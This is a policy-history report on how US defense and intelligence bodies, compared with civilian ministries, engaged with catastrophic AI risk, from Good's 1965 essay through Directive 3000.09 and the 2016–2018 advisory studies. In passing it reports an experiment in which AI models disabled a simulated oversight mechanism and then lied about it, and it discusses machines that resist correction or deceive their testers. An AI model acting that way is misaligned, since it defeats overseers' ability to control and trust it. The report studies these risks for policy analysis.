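# Defense establishments and civilian ministries on catastrophic AI risk: who engaged first, and why

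## What is being compared, and what counts as engaging with catastrophic AI risk?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes or enables harm on the scale of mass death, war between great powers or a permanent loss of human control. Governments now write about this risk, fund research on it and run offices that deal with it. A common claim in AI policy is that the defense establishment (armed forces, their research agencies and national security think tanks) took the risk seriously before civilian departments did. Whether the claim is true depends a good deal on what counts as a risk, as a defense body and as taking a risk seriously.

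What counts as engaging also depends on which kind of AI a document is about. Narrow AI does one job or a few, such as recognizing vehicles in photographs. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) can match people across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is far more capable than the best human experts. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Defense writers have used some of these distinctions for years. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense* (2017), from HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, has a section on narrow, general and superintelligent AI.

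Definitions vary. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review published by Britain's science ministry, reserves "AGI" for a system that equals or surpasses people on "all or almost all" cognitive tasks. According to the bill-tracking site ModernAction, a 2025 US Senate bill covered any system with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. "Superintelligence" has become even harder to search for, because US agencies have had to write "Super Intelligence" for all kinds of AI since September 2026 (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

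### Four kinds of risk

Official papers often put several dangers under one heading. A ministry can work hard on one of them and neglect the rest, so it helps to distinguish four kinds of danger.

Accidents in weapons and command systems happen when a machine does something its operators did not want during normal operation. In March 2003 a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members, after the system classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. An accident like that is far from a catastrophe, but it could become one if the weapon were nuclear or if a rival government mistook the error for an attack.

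Escalation between states is the danger that machines push governments toward a war none of them chose. On September 26, 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report false. No AI in the modern sense was involved, but the worry is that faster software would give an officer in Petrov's position less time to question a warning, or would remove the officer from the decision.

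Deliberate misuse requires a person who intends harm. Biological weapons are the standard example, though cyberattacks are more common. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or reverse. The evidence so far comes mostly from small-scale versions. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Full-scale loss of control would require a system that is able to undermine human control, a propensity to do so, and a deployment that gives the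 system enough access and permission to do harm. Experts disagree sharply about how likely this is. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time.

The word "autonomous" blurs the line between accidents and loss of control because it can describe either a weapon that follows complicated rules without a person at the controls or a machine that sets its own goals. The scientific panel JASON criticized this ambiguity in a Pentagon study of January 2017, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A military rule about autonomous weapons may therefore deal thoroughly with accidents but have no bearing on machines that set their own goals.

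A recent American law shows how the four are combined in practice. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), as recorded in AGORA, requires a single Pentagon committee to work on preventing misuse of advanced AI, on the ability of humans to override it, and on what adversaries might do with AGI. The law does not define AGI and has no clause on escalation. The *International AI Safety Report*, a civilian document, has sections on cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control, but none on weapons accidents or escalation between states. Anyone who treats its table of contents as the list of AI dangers will miss much of what defense bodies have worked on, and anyone who starts from weapons policy will miss much of the civilian work.

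### The defense side

The defense establishment consists of defense ministries, armed forces, and their research agencies, advisory panels, war colleges and contracted think tanks. In the United States, some of these bodies are much more closely connected than others to the head of the Department of Defense (which the current administration calls the Department of War).

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is the part of the Department of Defense that pays universities and companies to do high-risk research. Its director reports to the under secretary for research and engineering. DARPA has funded AI research almost since the field began. The timeline in RAND's *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence* lists DARPA funding for an AI laboratory at MIT in 1963.

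IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, does similar work for the intelligence agencies. It dates from 2007 and, according to IARPA's *About Us*, has no operational mission; it hands its results to the agencies, which decide what to use. It belongs to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), and ODNI's *Leadership* page describes the director as the president's principal adviser on intelligence. An IARPA program is therefore evidence about the intelligence agencies, and counting it for the military overstates the military's record.

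The Office of Net Assessment had a narrower task. From 1973 it compared American military strength with that of rivals, often looking twenty or thirty years ahead, and gave its assessments to the secretary of defense. Secretary Pete Hegseth closed it in 2025 and then restored it with a smaller budget. Its current status is a little unclear because the Department of Defense's *Key Officials* (2026) lists "Net Assessment" under former and disestablished positions.

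JASON and the Defense Science Board both bring in outsiders. JASON is a group of independent scientists who have advised the Pentagon for more than sixty years under a contract that an outside organization manages. It has also worked for the Census Bureau and the health department (Federation of American Scientists, 2019), so the military did not necessarily request a given JASON study. The Defense Science Board, a federal advisory committee, reported to the Pentagon's leaders until January 2026, when Hegseth ordered it to merge with another panel into a new science, technology and innovation board (War Department, 2026).

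War colleges teach senior officers and answer to the armed services or the joint military leadership. Their professors and students publish often, usually with a disclaimer that the views are the author's own. RAND is a private nonprofit that runs research centers for the Pentagon and other clients, and must deliver the studies they order. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an independent think tank with its own board and a range of donors, is less closely tied to the Pentagon. It influences the Pentagon mainly through its publications and the people who move between the two.

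### The civilian side

In this comparison, a civilian department is a ministry or agency outside the military and intelligence chain of command, responsible for an area such as science, commerce, industry or home affairs. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president and coordinates science policy across the government. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, develops measurements and technical standards, most of them voluntary for companies. The Department of Homeland Security protects borders and infrastructure, and the Department of Energy runs the national laboratories; both have secretaries who answer to the president. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology answers to Parliament through its ministers. It houses the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models and provided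 part of the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*.

The two sides overlap. Homeland Security contains an intelligence office that, Defense One (2026) reported, would remain a member of the intelligence community under a planned reorganization. When President Trump ordered an AI action plan in January 2025, OSTP had to write it with the national security adviser and others, according to MeriTalk's *White House Aims for AI Action Plan Within 6 Months*. The Energy Department is the hardest to classify because it runs civilian science and also maintains the country's nuclear warheads. Calling it civilian makes sense when it builds an AI platform for scientists, but less sense when its weapons experts assess what information a model can give about warheads.

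### Five levels of engagement

Taking catastrophic AI risk seriously can mean anything from a sentence in a speech to a law. The scale below orders these commitments from least to most constraining.

| Level | What counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | An official document or speech names the risk | The author may be dismissing it |
| Commissioned study | A government body orders an inquiry into the risk | The body may ignore the answer |
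| Funded research | Public money goes into measuring or reducing the risk | The results may never reach practice |
| Standing office | A team or committee has the risk as its continuing job | It may have no power over anyone |
| Binding rule | A law, order or directive requires or forbids something because of the risk | Enforcement may be weak |

A document that mentions advanced AI may encourage its readers to prepare for it or to wait. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) mentioned human-level AI to tell lawmakers that experts generally thought it was many decades away, which gave them a reason to wait. Spending figures are just as easy to misread. The same report puts the Pentagon's unclassified investment in AI at just over $600 million in fiscal 2016 and $927 million in fiscal 2020, but those sums were for AI in general. Only the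 part spent on understanding or preventing severe failures counts as engagement here.

A body can also lead at one level and trail at another. JASON discussed AGI for the Pentagon in its 2017 study. A later law required the Pentagon to set up a committee on AGI by April 1, 2026, more than nine years after the study. A civilian ministry that ignored AGI in 2017 and opened a testing office in 2023 would have mentioned it later than the Pentagon but acted sooner. Neither date alone settles who engaged first, because an early mention shows foresight, while opening an office shows a willingness to commit staff and political capital.

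The committee is hard to classify. It must meet at least every three months, and its two chairs are the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian and the country's second-ranking military officer, which gives it more weight than most advisory bodies have. But its legal mandate ends on December 31, 2027, and the law that created it requires the Pentagon to hold meetings, develop policy and report, without itself limiting what any AI system may do. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, of the Institute for Law & AI, list the committee among the requirements that Congress placed on the department, so it is better evidence of concern in Congress than in the Pentagon.

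Secrecy also distorts the comparison. According to the Federal Register's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026), all three days of the new science board's May 2026 meeting were to be closed to the public. The AGI committee's report to Congress may have a classified annex. A defense body may therefore have started thinking about a risk earlier than the public record shows. Civilian departments withhold papers too (the Agriculture Department once refused to release an unclassified JASON study of crop production), but they have fewer ways to keep a whole line of work secret.

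### Why a think tank's report is weak evidence

Much of the early writing on AI and war comes from think tanks and advisory panels, and it does not necessarily represent the view of the ministry that paid for it. *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf 2020) describes how one such study came about. Congress required by law that the Pentagon's senior AI official complete a study of AI. In December 2018 the director of the Pentagon's AI center asked RAND for an "independent assessment" in the same spirit. RAND's team then consulted the congressional staff who had drafted the law and reduced its language to three objectives. The published report thus reflects the interests of legislators, a Pentagon official and a research team, and its cover does not show whose concern it expresses. According to RAND's own brief, the central question was how well the department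 could build or buy, test and sustain AI at scale, not catastrophic risk.

Advisers also disagree with one another, so a ministry cannot accept all their advice. POGO's *JASON and the Bureaucrats* recounts that in 1967 members of JASON were alarmed by a finding from war games, some of them RAND's, that nuclear weapons might help in Vietnam. JASON and RAND both worked for the Pentagon. Advisers sometimes disagree with the ministry too. When Hegseth moved to close the Office of Net Assessment, a CNAS commentary (2025) called for an urgent review of the decision.

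A defense ministry can stop paying for outside research. The Pentagon confirmed in 2019 that it was ending JASON's long-standing contract (Defense News, *Pentagon confirms it is ending the Jason advisory contract*, 2019), and Congress had to tell it to make a new arrangement (Federation of American Scientists, 2019). The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that depends on Pentagon work, suffered when Hegseth cut the weapons-testing office from 118 civilian employees to 30 and ended the office's contractor support, CBS News reported. An organization that depends on a sponsor has some reason to study what the sponsor wants studied, so its choice of topic is weak evidence of the sponsor's interests. Its conclusions are its own, and evidence that the ministry accepted them has to come from something that committed the ministry's money or limited its freedom of action, such as a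 budget line or a directive signed by the secretary.

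## What did defense institutions do about dangerous machines before 2016?

Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had spent about twenty years in defense and intelligence work, made the best-known early argument that a machine might escape human control. During the war he was the main statistician under Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking center. In 1965 he published an essay on what would follow if someone built a machine cleverer than any human.

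### Good's intelligence explosion

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good expected this "intelligence explosion" to leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

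Good also responded to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in August 1962 that building a machine with human intelligence would be pointless because there was an easier and more usual way to make human brains. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money. But he thought that anyone who could build one could probably reach ultraintelligence for about double the cost, so the human level would not be a natural place to stop.

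The argument has two weak points. Good treated the explosion as certain once the first machine existed, but whether it happens depends on how hard each improvement is. If each generation has more difficulty designing the next, the gains may shrink so quickly that ability levels off. The condition about docility is also partly circular, because people could trust a machine's advice on how to control it only if they already controlled it well enough to get honest advice.

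Good claimed in his opening sentence that human survival depended on building the machine early. He put its value at a "megakeynes", a million times what the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth to the world, but added that he was unsure whether that value would be positive or negative and that the human race might become redundant.

Good's employment record links the essay to defense money. In his curriculum vitae, Good (2004) listed eleven years at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, then three at the Admiralty Research Laboratory, and then a consultancy from 1962 to 1964 at the Institute for Defense Analyses. He worked in its Communications Research Division, which did mathematics for American codebreakers. He gave the talks behind the essay in October 1962 and January 1963, finished a draft in April 1963 and revised it in May 1964, so he did most or all of the writing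 during the consultancy. In the essay, he thanks Mrs. Euthie Anthony of the institute for typing it.

The essay's thanks to a typist do not show that a defense agency sponsored it. The title page gives Good's next two affiliations, an Oxford college and a civilian computing laboratory, and mentions no defense contract. Defense money employed Good, who thought about machines beyond human control, and perhaps gave him the time to do it. Nothing suggests that the Pentagon asked for the essay or acted on it, so it does not count even as an official mention on the scale of engagement.

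Good's idea reached the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, before he published it. Howard Campaigne of the NSA read a paper on intelligent machines to a military electronics conference in September 1964. Its bibliography, which the bookseller Ptak has reproduced, lists a May 1963 text by Good on the "Ultra-Intelligent Machine". Campaigne (1964) wrote in *Time Is* that if there is no limit to how much a machine can learn, it is the last invention people will ever have to make, "as I. J. Good says". He left out Good's condition about control, though the 1963 text may not have contained it.

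The rest of the paper does not discuss danger. Campaigne, an intelligence official, worried about whether a thinking machine could communicate with its users, and told the legend of Roger Bacon's talking head, which smashed itself when nobody understood it. He took the most alarming idea in the field only as a reason to go ahead. He thought that if a thinking machine could be built, people had to build it as "a matter of self-respect", and he compared the task to climbing Everest.

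### Objections to Strategic Computing

In the 1980s, warnings about dangerous machines came mostly from outside the Pentagon. DARPA announced its Strategic Computing program in October 1983 and planned to spend about $600 million on machine intelligence over five years. It promised the Army a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force an automated assistant for pilots, and the Navy a system to help manage battles around an aircraft carrier. DARPA also predicted in the plan that commanders defending against nuclear missiles would have so little time to react that they would probably have to rely almost completely on automated systems.

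Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman published a reply in 1984 on behalf of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group of computer scientists worried about nuclear war. They argued that a program can handle only the kinds of situation its designers foresaw, that war keeps producing new ones, and that nobody could rehearse a nuclear war to find the program's mistakes. They thought adding AI would not help, because an intelligent program's knowledge of the world would have the same gaps. Ornstein had helped build the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which the Pentagon funded through DARPA.

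In April 1984 DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, and the president's science adviser, George Keyworth, acknowledged to a Senate committee that missile defense might leave so little time that a computer would have to decide whether to fire. When Senator Joseph Biden raised the possibility of the president making a mistake, Cooper suggested that technology might prevent it.

The following year David Parnas, a software engineering specialist, resigned from the Pentagon's advisory panel on computing for missile defense because he believed that nobody could ever be justified in trusting the software. The rest of the panel conceded that the designs under study required more than software could deliver, but thought that a looser, decentralized system could work. The whole dispute was about accidents and escalation. The Pentagon studied the problem only after critics pressed it to, and it treated unreliability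 as a reason to change the design rather than stop the program.

### Paying for robot ethics

Two decades later the armed services began to fund research on whether robots could follow moral and legal rules. From 2006 the Army Research Office supported Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, who designed an "ethical governor", software that would block any proposed attack that broke the laws of war or the rules of engagement.

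In 2014 the Office of Naval Research awarded $7.5 million over five years to a group of universities, including Tufts and Brown, to study what moral competence consists of and whether a robot could have it. The researchers gave the example of a robot that is carrying urgent medicine to a field hospital when it comes across a Marine with a broken leg and has to decide whether to stop.

These projects count as funded research, and the Navy's sum was large for a field with little money. They dealt with whether machines that people had sent on a mission would act lawfully. An ethical governor also depends on accurate information, so a check for lawfulness would not have stopped the Patriot battery that mistook a British jet for a missile in 2003.

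### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's most serious commitment in these years was a rule for its own weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually called Directive 3000.09. Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter signed it on November 21 of that year, before United Nations talks on such weapons began in 2014. It reaches the top level of the scale because it is a binding rule, although it binds only the Department of Defense.

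The directive assigns responsibility for autonomy in weapons and aims to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". This term means any use of force that harms people or damages objects the operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. The directive defines failure broadly, to include human error, bad code, jamming, enemy hacking and unanticipated situations on the battlefield.

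The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, from design to use in combat. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a homing missile, is meant to attack only targets that a person has selected. The directive leaves out cyber systems, unarmed drones, mines and unguided munitions. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who oversaw the policy in 2023, told reporters that other policies already governed cyber systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

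Every covered weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can meet this requirement by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then picks its own targets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). A person does not have to approve each shot, though readers often think the policy requires it. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the policy.

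Developers must test weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must complete its attack within the time its commander intended, and if it cannot, it must stop or request instructions. Operators need clear ways to switch its functions on and off. Developers must also test for "unanticipated emergent behavior", which is behavior that nobody designed and that appears when the system operates in a complicated environment. If the software changes after the first operational tests, they must test the weapon again. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, that would include changes that result from machine learning, so a weapon could not keep learning in the field without further testing.

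The Department of Defense requires two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve some weapons before formal development and again before use. In 2012 it exempted three groups from this senior review: semi-autonomous weapons; human-supervised autonomous weapons that defend a crewed base or vehicle against sudden or massed attack and do not select people as targets; and systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some electronic jamming, against equipment. A Patriot battery guarding a base probably falls under the second exemption, so it would face the testing rules but not the senior review.

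The deputy secretary of defense could waive the requirements of the senior review, except the legal review, when the military need was urgent.

### The 2023 revision

Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks replaced the text in January 2023. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) keeps the basic structure but changes several provisions.

| Provision | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Supervised systems protecting crewed bases and vehicles | Also supervised systems protecting deployed drones and uncrewed vessels |
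| Changes to an approved weapon | Further testing | Also a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings differ substantially |
| Emergency waiver | Cannot remove the legal review | States no such exception, though a separate clause still requires legal reviews |
| Artificial intelligence | Not mentioned | Must follow the department's 2020 ethical principles, including an ability to deactivate systems that misbehave |
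| Advice to reviewers | No standing group | A working group of officials from across the department |

The revision also added a sentence to the definition of failure, under which minimizing failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not avoiding all risk by never firing. Any army that uses weapons has to accept something like this, but the sentence shows that the directive weighs safety against military usefulness rather than choosing weapons by their worst-case performance.

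It is hard to tell how much the senior review has restrained anyone. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to go through it. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review, or the deputy secretary had granted waivers. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), an official declined to discuss individual systems when campaigners asked again in January 2023. The group also complained that the new text did nothing to stop such weapons from spreading.

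A more favorable explanation for the empty record is that the review, which CSIS describes as extremely rigorous, may discourage people from proposing risky weapons at all. Public evidence is not enough to tell whether the review deterred such proposals or was simply irrelevant. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has since passed laws requiring an annual report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notice of any waiver.

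### Which dangers the directive addresses

The directive deals thoroughly with weapons accidents. Its definitions, tests and review questions all concern machines that hit the wrong target, and it was in force years before large language models brought AI failures into public debate.

It bears on escalation only indirectly. A weapon that stops when it exceeds its commander's intentions is less likely to start a fight by mistake, but reviewers do not have to consider how a rival government might interpret an error, or what happens when two countries' autonomous systems react to each other. Neither version mentions nuclear weapons.

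The directive addresses misuse by requiring protection against tampering and hacking, which makes it harder for an enemy to take over an American weapon. It does not cover a terrorist who uses AI to design a pathogen, and because it excludes cyber systems, it also leaves out another common form of misuse.

The 2012 text uses the phrase "loss of control", but its policy section refers to loss of control "to unauthorized parties", meaning people who seize the weapon. The 2023 version replaced the phrase with wording about unauthorized parties interfering with the system. Neither version covers a machine that pursues its own goals and resists correction, the possibility behind Good's condition that the machine be docile.

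Some of the safeguards, especially the off switch and the search for emergent behavior, would still help against such a machine. But they depend on a system behaving in tests roughly as it will in the field, and a machine that can deceive its testers might not. The 2023 text also explicitly excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, so an AI model that plans operations or writes military software could fall outside the directive, however capable it was.

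*National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which President Trump signed on June 5, 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive again and ordered a review every year after that. The stated aim is to adopt AI systems that respect the chain of command.

Congress has considered turning parts of the policy into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reported that a Senate committee's draft defense bill would write the existing review process into statute, create a record of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The House committee's version was shorter and left more to the Pentagon. The Senate draft would have the Pentagon's weapons-testing office check that systems work as expected, but Hegseth had already cut that office's staff, and the Pentagon's budget request for the year proposed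 cutting its funding by two-thirds.

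## What did defense and intelligence studies say about advanced AI from 2016 to 2024?

Directive 3000.09 dealt with weapons that engineers could already build. Starting in 2016, American defense and intelligence bodies also ordered studies of where AI as a whole was heading. These studies are much of the evidence that defense establishments engaged early, but they contradict one another. In January 2017 a panel of scientists told the Pentagon that fears of AI destroying humanity were uninformed. Six months later two Harvard researchers told an intelligence agency that the danger was plausible enough to plan for.

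### The Pentagon's advisers in 2016 and 2017

The under secretary of defense for acquisition, technology and logistics requested the Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016). Zenko's *The Pentagon Plans for Autonomous Systems* dates the request to 2014 and gives its purpose as "to facilitate greater operational use of autonomy". The study's members therefore looked for obstacles to remove, and they found many in testing, purchasing, cybersecurity and training.

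The Defense Science Board's 2016 *Summer Study on Autonomy* acknowledged "potential perils" but mainly concluded that autonomy had reached a tipping point in value. It argued that the Pentagon had to adopt autonomy faster because commercial markets were giving adversaries the same technology. The study treated safety as a matter of trust, meaning that people should be able to tell whether a system is operating reliably "within its envelope of competence" and intervene if it is not. That is a demanding standard for software that learns, and the board also called for new testing methods. But the Federation of American Scientists, in *Autonomous Military Technology at a "Tipping Point"*, observed that the board did not consider catastrophic failures in any depth. The board's study helped shape the Third Offset Strategy, the Pentagon's plan to gain an edge over powerful rivals through new technology,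 so its influence favored faster adoption.

The Office of Net Assessment also held a summer study of AI in 2016. Very little about it is public, so it shows little more than that the Pentagon's long-range forecasters were interested in the subject.

The Pentagon's research and engineering office sponsored JASON's January 2017 study, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence*, to advise on investment. The panel described AGI as a small research area that was better known than its size or success justified, and recommended that the Pentagon's spending on it be "modest". It thought AI that helps people do their own work better was a much more promising use of the money.

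JASON also addressed the fear of extinction. As quoted in Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, the panel traced warnings like Elon Musk's to "dire predictions about one small area of research within AI" and thought the warnings did not fit the areas where the field was advancing fastest. The panel found "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI", as quoted in ITPro's *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity*.

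JASON's view that existential threats from AI were unlikely in the near term was common at the time. The Congressional Research Service told lawmakers much the same in 2018. Even Max Tegmark, a cosmologist who had co-founded the Future of Life Institute to support research on dangers to humanity, agreed with JASON, and he told Motherboard that autonomous weapons were the urgent problem.

JASON's reasoning was weaker than its confident tone suggested. The size of a research field is a poor guide to how dangerous its eventual products might be, and a lack of present signs of AGI suggests that it will arrive later, not that it will be safe. The panel also assumed that AGI, if it came, would come from a separate line of research, but the frontier models of the 2020s grew out of the same neural networks whose successes the panel was describing. JASON noticed that the boundary between existing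 AI and AGI kept moving as AI succeeded at more tasks, but it did not treat this as a warning.

The JASON panel was much more worried about reliability. In a passage that the Federation of American Scientists reproduced, it wrote that deep neural networks work in an "almost unknowably intricate" way and fail in ways for which people have little intuition and engineers have few established methods. Testers check ordinary software against a specification of what it should do in each situation. A neural network learns its behavior from examples, so testers often have nothing equivalent to check it against, and no set of examples covers everything that can happen in a war. JASON was not sure that the usual validation methods could be adapted to neural networks. It called this a potential roadblock to military use, especially for lethal systems, and recommended that the Pentagon help turn AI into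 a proper branch of engineering.

JASON told the Pentagon not to worry about machines with their own goals, but also that nobody could verify what the most successful kind of AI would do. These conclusions are in tension, and the warning about verification has held up far better. It applies directly to weapons accidents. It would also apply to loss of control, because without a way to verify how a system will behave, people cannot know whether it will accept correction.

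How the Pentagon used the advice is less clear. A spokesperson told Motherboard that officials read all JASON reports and weigh them when choosing research investments. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists called the reports purely advisory, but pointed out that JASON writes them only because the Pentagon requests and pays for them. The study therefore counts as an early commissioned study of AGI. An official who read it would have been reassured about the risk of extinction. However, the panel received only unclassified briefings, mostly from academics, and none on weapons under development, so its view was partial.

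### The Belfer Center study for IARPA

The intelligence agencies got different advice. Allen and Chan (2017) wrote *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* for Jason Matheny, then the director of IARPA, who had previously worked in catastrophic risk research. Harvard's Belfer Center published the study in July 2017. A later Congressional Research Service report has the same title but very different content.

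Allen and Chan proposed three goals for American policy: keeping the country's technological lead, supporting peaceful and commercial use, and managing catastrophic risk. They expected AI to matter at least as much to national security as nuclear weapons, aircraft, computers and biotechnology had. The Washington Times (2017) quoted their statement that, under "speculative but plausible hypotheses," general AI and especially superintelligence were a potential threat to humanity's existence. Most of the study dealt with nearer-term problems, such as cheap long-range drones used by weak states, automated hacking, and forged audio and video.

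Their method was to look for patterns in four earlier technologies.

| Case | What Allen and Chan took from it |
|---|---|
| Nuclear | Radical technology leads governments to consider radical policies, and AI may do the same |
| Aerospace | An 1899 treaty banned bombing from the air, but governments soon abandoned restraint, so a complete ban on military AI is unrealistic |
| Cyber | Skilled attacks that now need many experts may become automated and easy to buy |
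| Biotech | As biological weapons became cheaper and simpler, the United States moved from developing them to giving them up |

Allen and Chan also concluded from the aerospace case that a government has to restrain commercial activity as well as promote it. After the Second World War, Britain sold Rolls-Royce Nene jet engines to the Soviet Union, which copied them for the MiG-15 fighters that later fought Western pilots over Korea. Allen and Chan found the biotech case more hopeful because it showed that a country's interests can change along with a technology, and that a government may be better off giving up a weapon that its weaker enemies could easily copy.

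In all four of Allen and Chan's cases, officials had to trade safety against performance, and they handled some risks much better than others. Their most important finding for catastrophic risk was that safety improved when the government created formal organizations responsible for it and gave them enough money, talented staff, and "the authority and access to win bureaucratic fights".

The finding is plausible, though four cases cannot prove it. Governments tend to set up safety bodies after accidents, when public attention and engineering knowledge are growing anyway, so some of the improvement might have come without the new organization. The comparison with AI is also imperfect. Aviation became safe partly because investigators could study one crash after another. An organization meant to prevent a permanent loss of control would have to learn from near misses and small failures, since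 the first full-scale case might leave nobody able to investigate.

Allen and Chan made eleven recommendations. Several were meant to secure a military advantage through war games to find disruptive uses of AI, more money for basic research, and heavy investment in ways of defeating an enemy's AI. Those on catastrophic risk were more unusual.

| Recommendation | Who should act |
|---|---|
| Study which uses of AI the United States should try to restrict by treaty | National Security Council and State Department |
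| Set up dedicated AI safety organizations | Defense Department and intelligence agencies |
| Fund research on fail-safe technology | DARPA |
| Explore technical defenses against AI forgeries | NIST and the NSA |

Allen and Chan wanted a safety effort that would cover all government and commercial use of AI, but they proposed placing the new organizations inside the defense and intelligence chain of command. They mentioned NIST, a civilian agency, only in connection with forgeries. In an online question session that August, Allen said that the White House had not yet addressed the military side of AI, according to Nextgov's *Now Is the Time to Think About How Artificial Intelligence Will Change War* (2017). The Obama administration's reports on AI had dealt with matters such as lost jobs.

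### Did anyone build the safety organizations?

In the defense authorization law for fiscal 2019, Congress created a temporary advisory commission on AI and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which was to coordinate the Pentagon's work to bring AI "into operational use", as Defense Media Network quoted the law. Neither was a safety organization of the kind Allen and Chan had described. The center's purpose was adoption, though it later took on the additional duty of coordinating the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. In 2022 the Pentagon merged it into a larger office for data and AI.

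The Belfer study's call for research may have had more effect, since agencies did some of what it recommended. DARPA started Assured Autonomy in 2017 to find ways to guarantee the safety of systems that learn. IARPA began TrojAI in 2019 to look for hidden triggers that an attacker could plant in a model during training. Both count as funded research on severe failures. However, DARPA probably planned its program before the study came out, so the study probably didn't prompt it.

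The intelligence agencies' closest equivalent to a standing office was the AI Security Center, which the NSA announced in September 2023, more than six years after the recommendation. The center works on protecting AI systems from theft and attack, which helps against misuse but is a different job from checking whether a system might escape its operators' control. By the study's standard, which called for staff, money and the power to win arguments, neither the Pentagon nor the intelligence agencies had built a dedicated AI safety organization by 2024. The AI futures committee that Congress later required the Pentagon to create came closer to being such an organization in its subject matter, but not in its power.

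The armed services also paid for studies of narrower questions. In fiscal 2017, RAND did a study of the ethics of military AI, commissioned by the Air Force's head of intelligence resources. The research team asked whether American leaders should restrain such weapons, and whether doing so would put the country at a disadvantage if rivals did not follow. That September, the Army Cyber Institute and Arizona State University published *The New Dogs of War* (Johnson, Vanatta and colleagues, 2017), on the threats the United States might face from weaponized AI. Studies of this kind show that officers were thinking about severe harm, mostly harm an enemy would inflict deliberately.

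### Losing control without an enemy

In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, argued that the American military was pursuing superiority in AI, synthetic biology and autonomous systems as if superiority and security were the same thing. He accepted the reasons for wanting superiority, but objected that it works by deterring attacks, and deterrence cannot prevent accidents.

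Danzig also argued that American progress gives destructive power to governments with lower safety standards and smaller safety budgets, because new military technology almost always spreads soon after its invention. As more complex systems come into contact with one another, they can interact badly in more ways. He concluded that progress toward superiority should be expected to raise the risk of accidents, and he predicted that the national security establishment would, on a number of occasions, "lose control of what it creates".

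Danzig used "loss of control" to mean accidents, sabotage and "emergent effects", the surprises that arise when complicated systems interact. The term covers a leaked pathogen as well as a machine that resists its operators, so its use in the title of a 2018 defense paper does not show early official worry about superintelligence. Danzig's doubts about human supervision are still relevant to that concern. He found that keeping "humans in the loop" was of little benefit and that the benefit was shrinking. If he was right, the human judgment that Directive 3000.09 requires gives less protection than it seems to.

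Danzig did not ask the United States to stop, but he wanted its military to plan for accidents with some of the energy it puts into planning for attacks, and to design systems that fail less destructively and recover more easily. He also wanted it to help its opponents control their systems, through shared reporting, common contingency plans and treaties. This last proposal is the hardest to act on because it means making a rival's weapons safer. Danzig admitted that he saw no way to eliminate the risks or even to keep them from growing.

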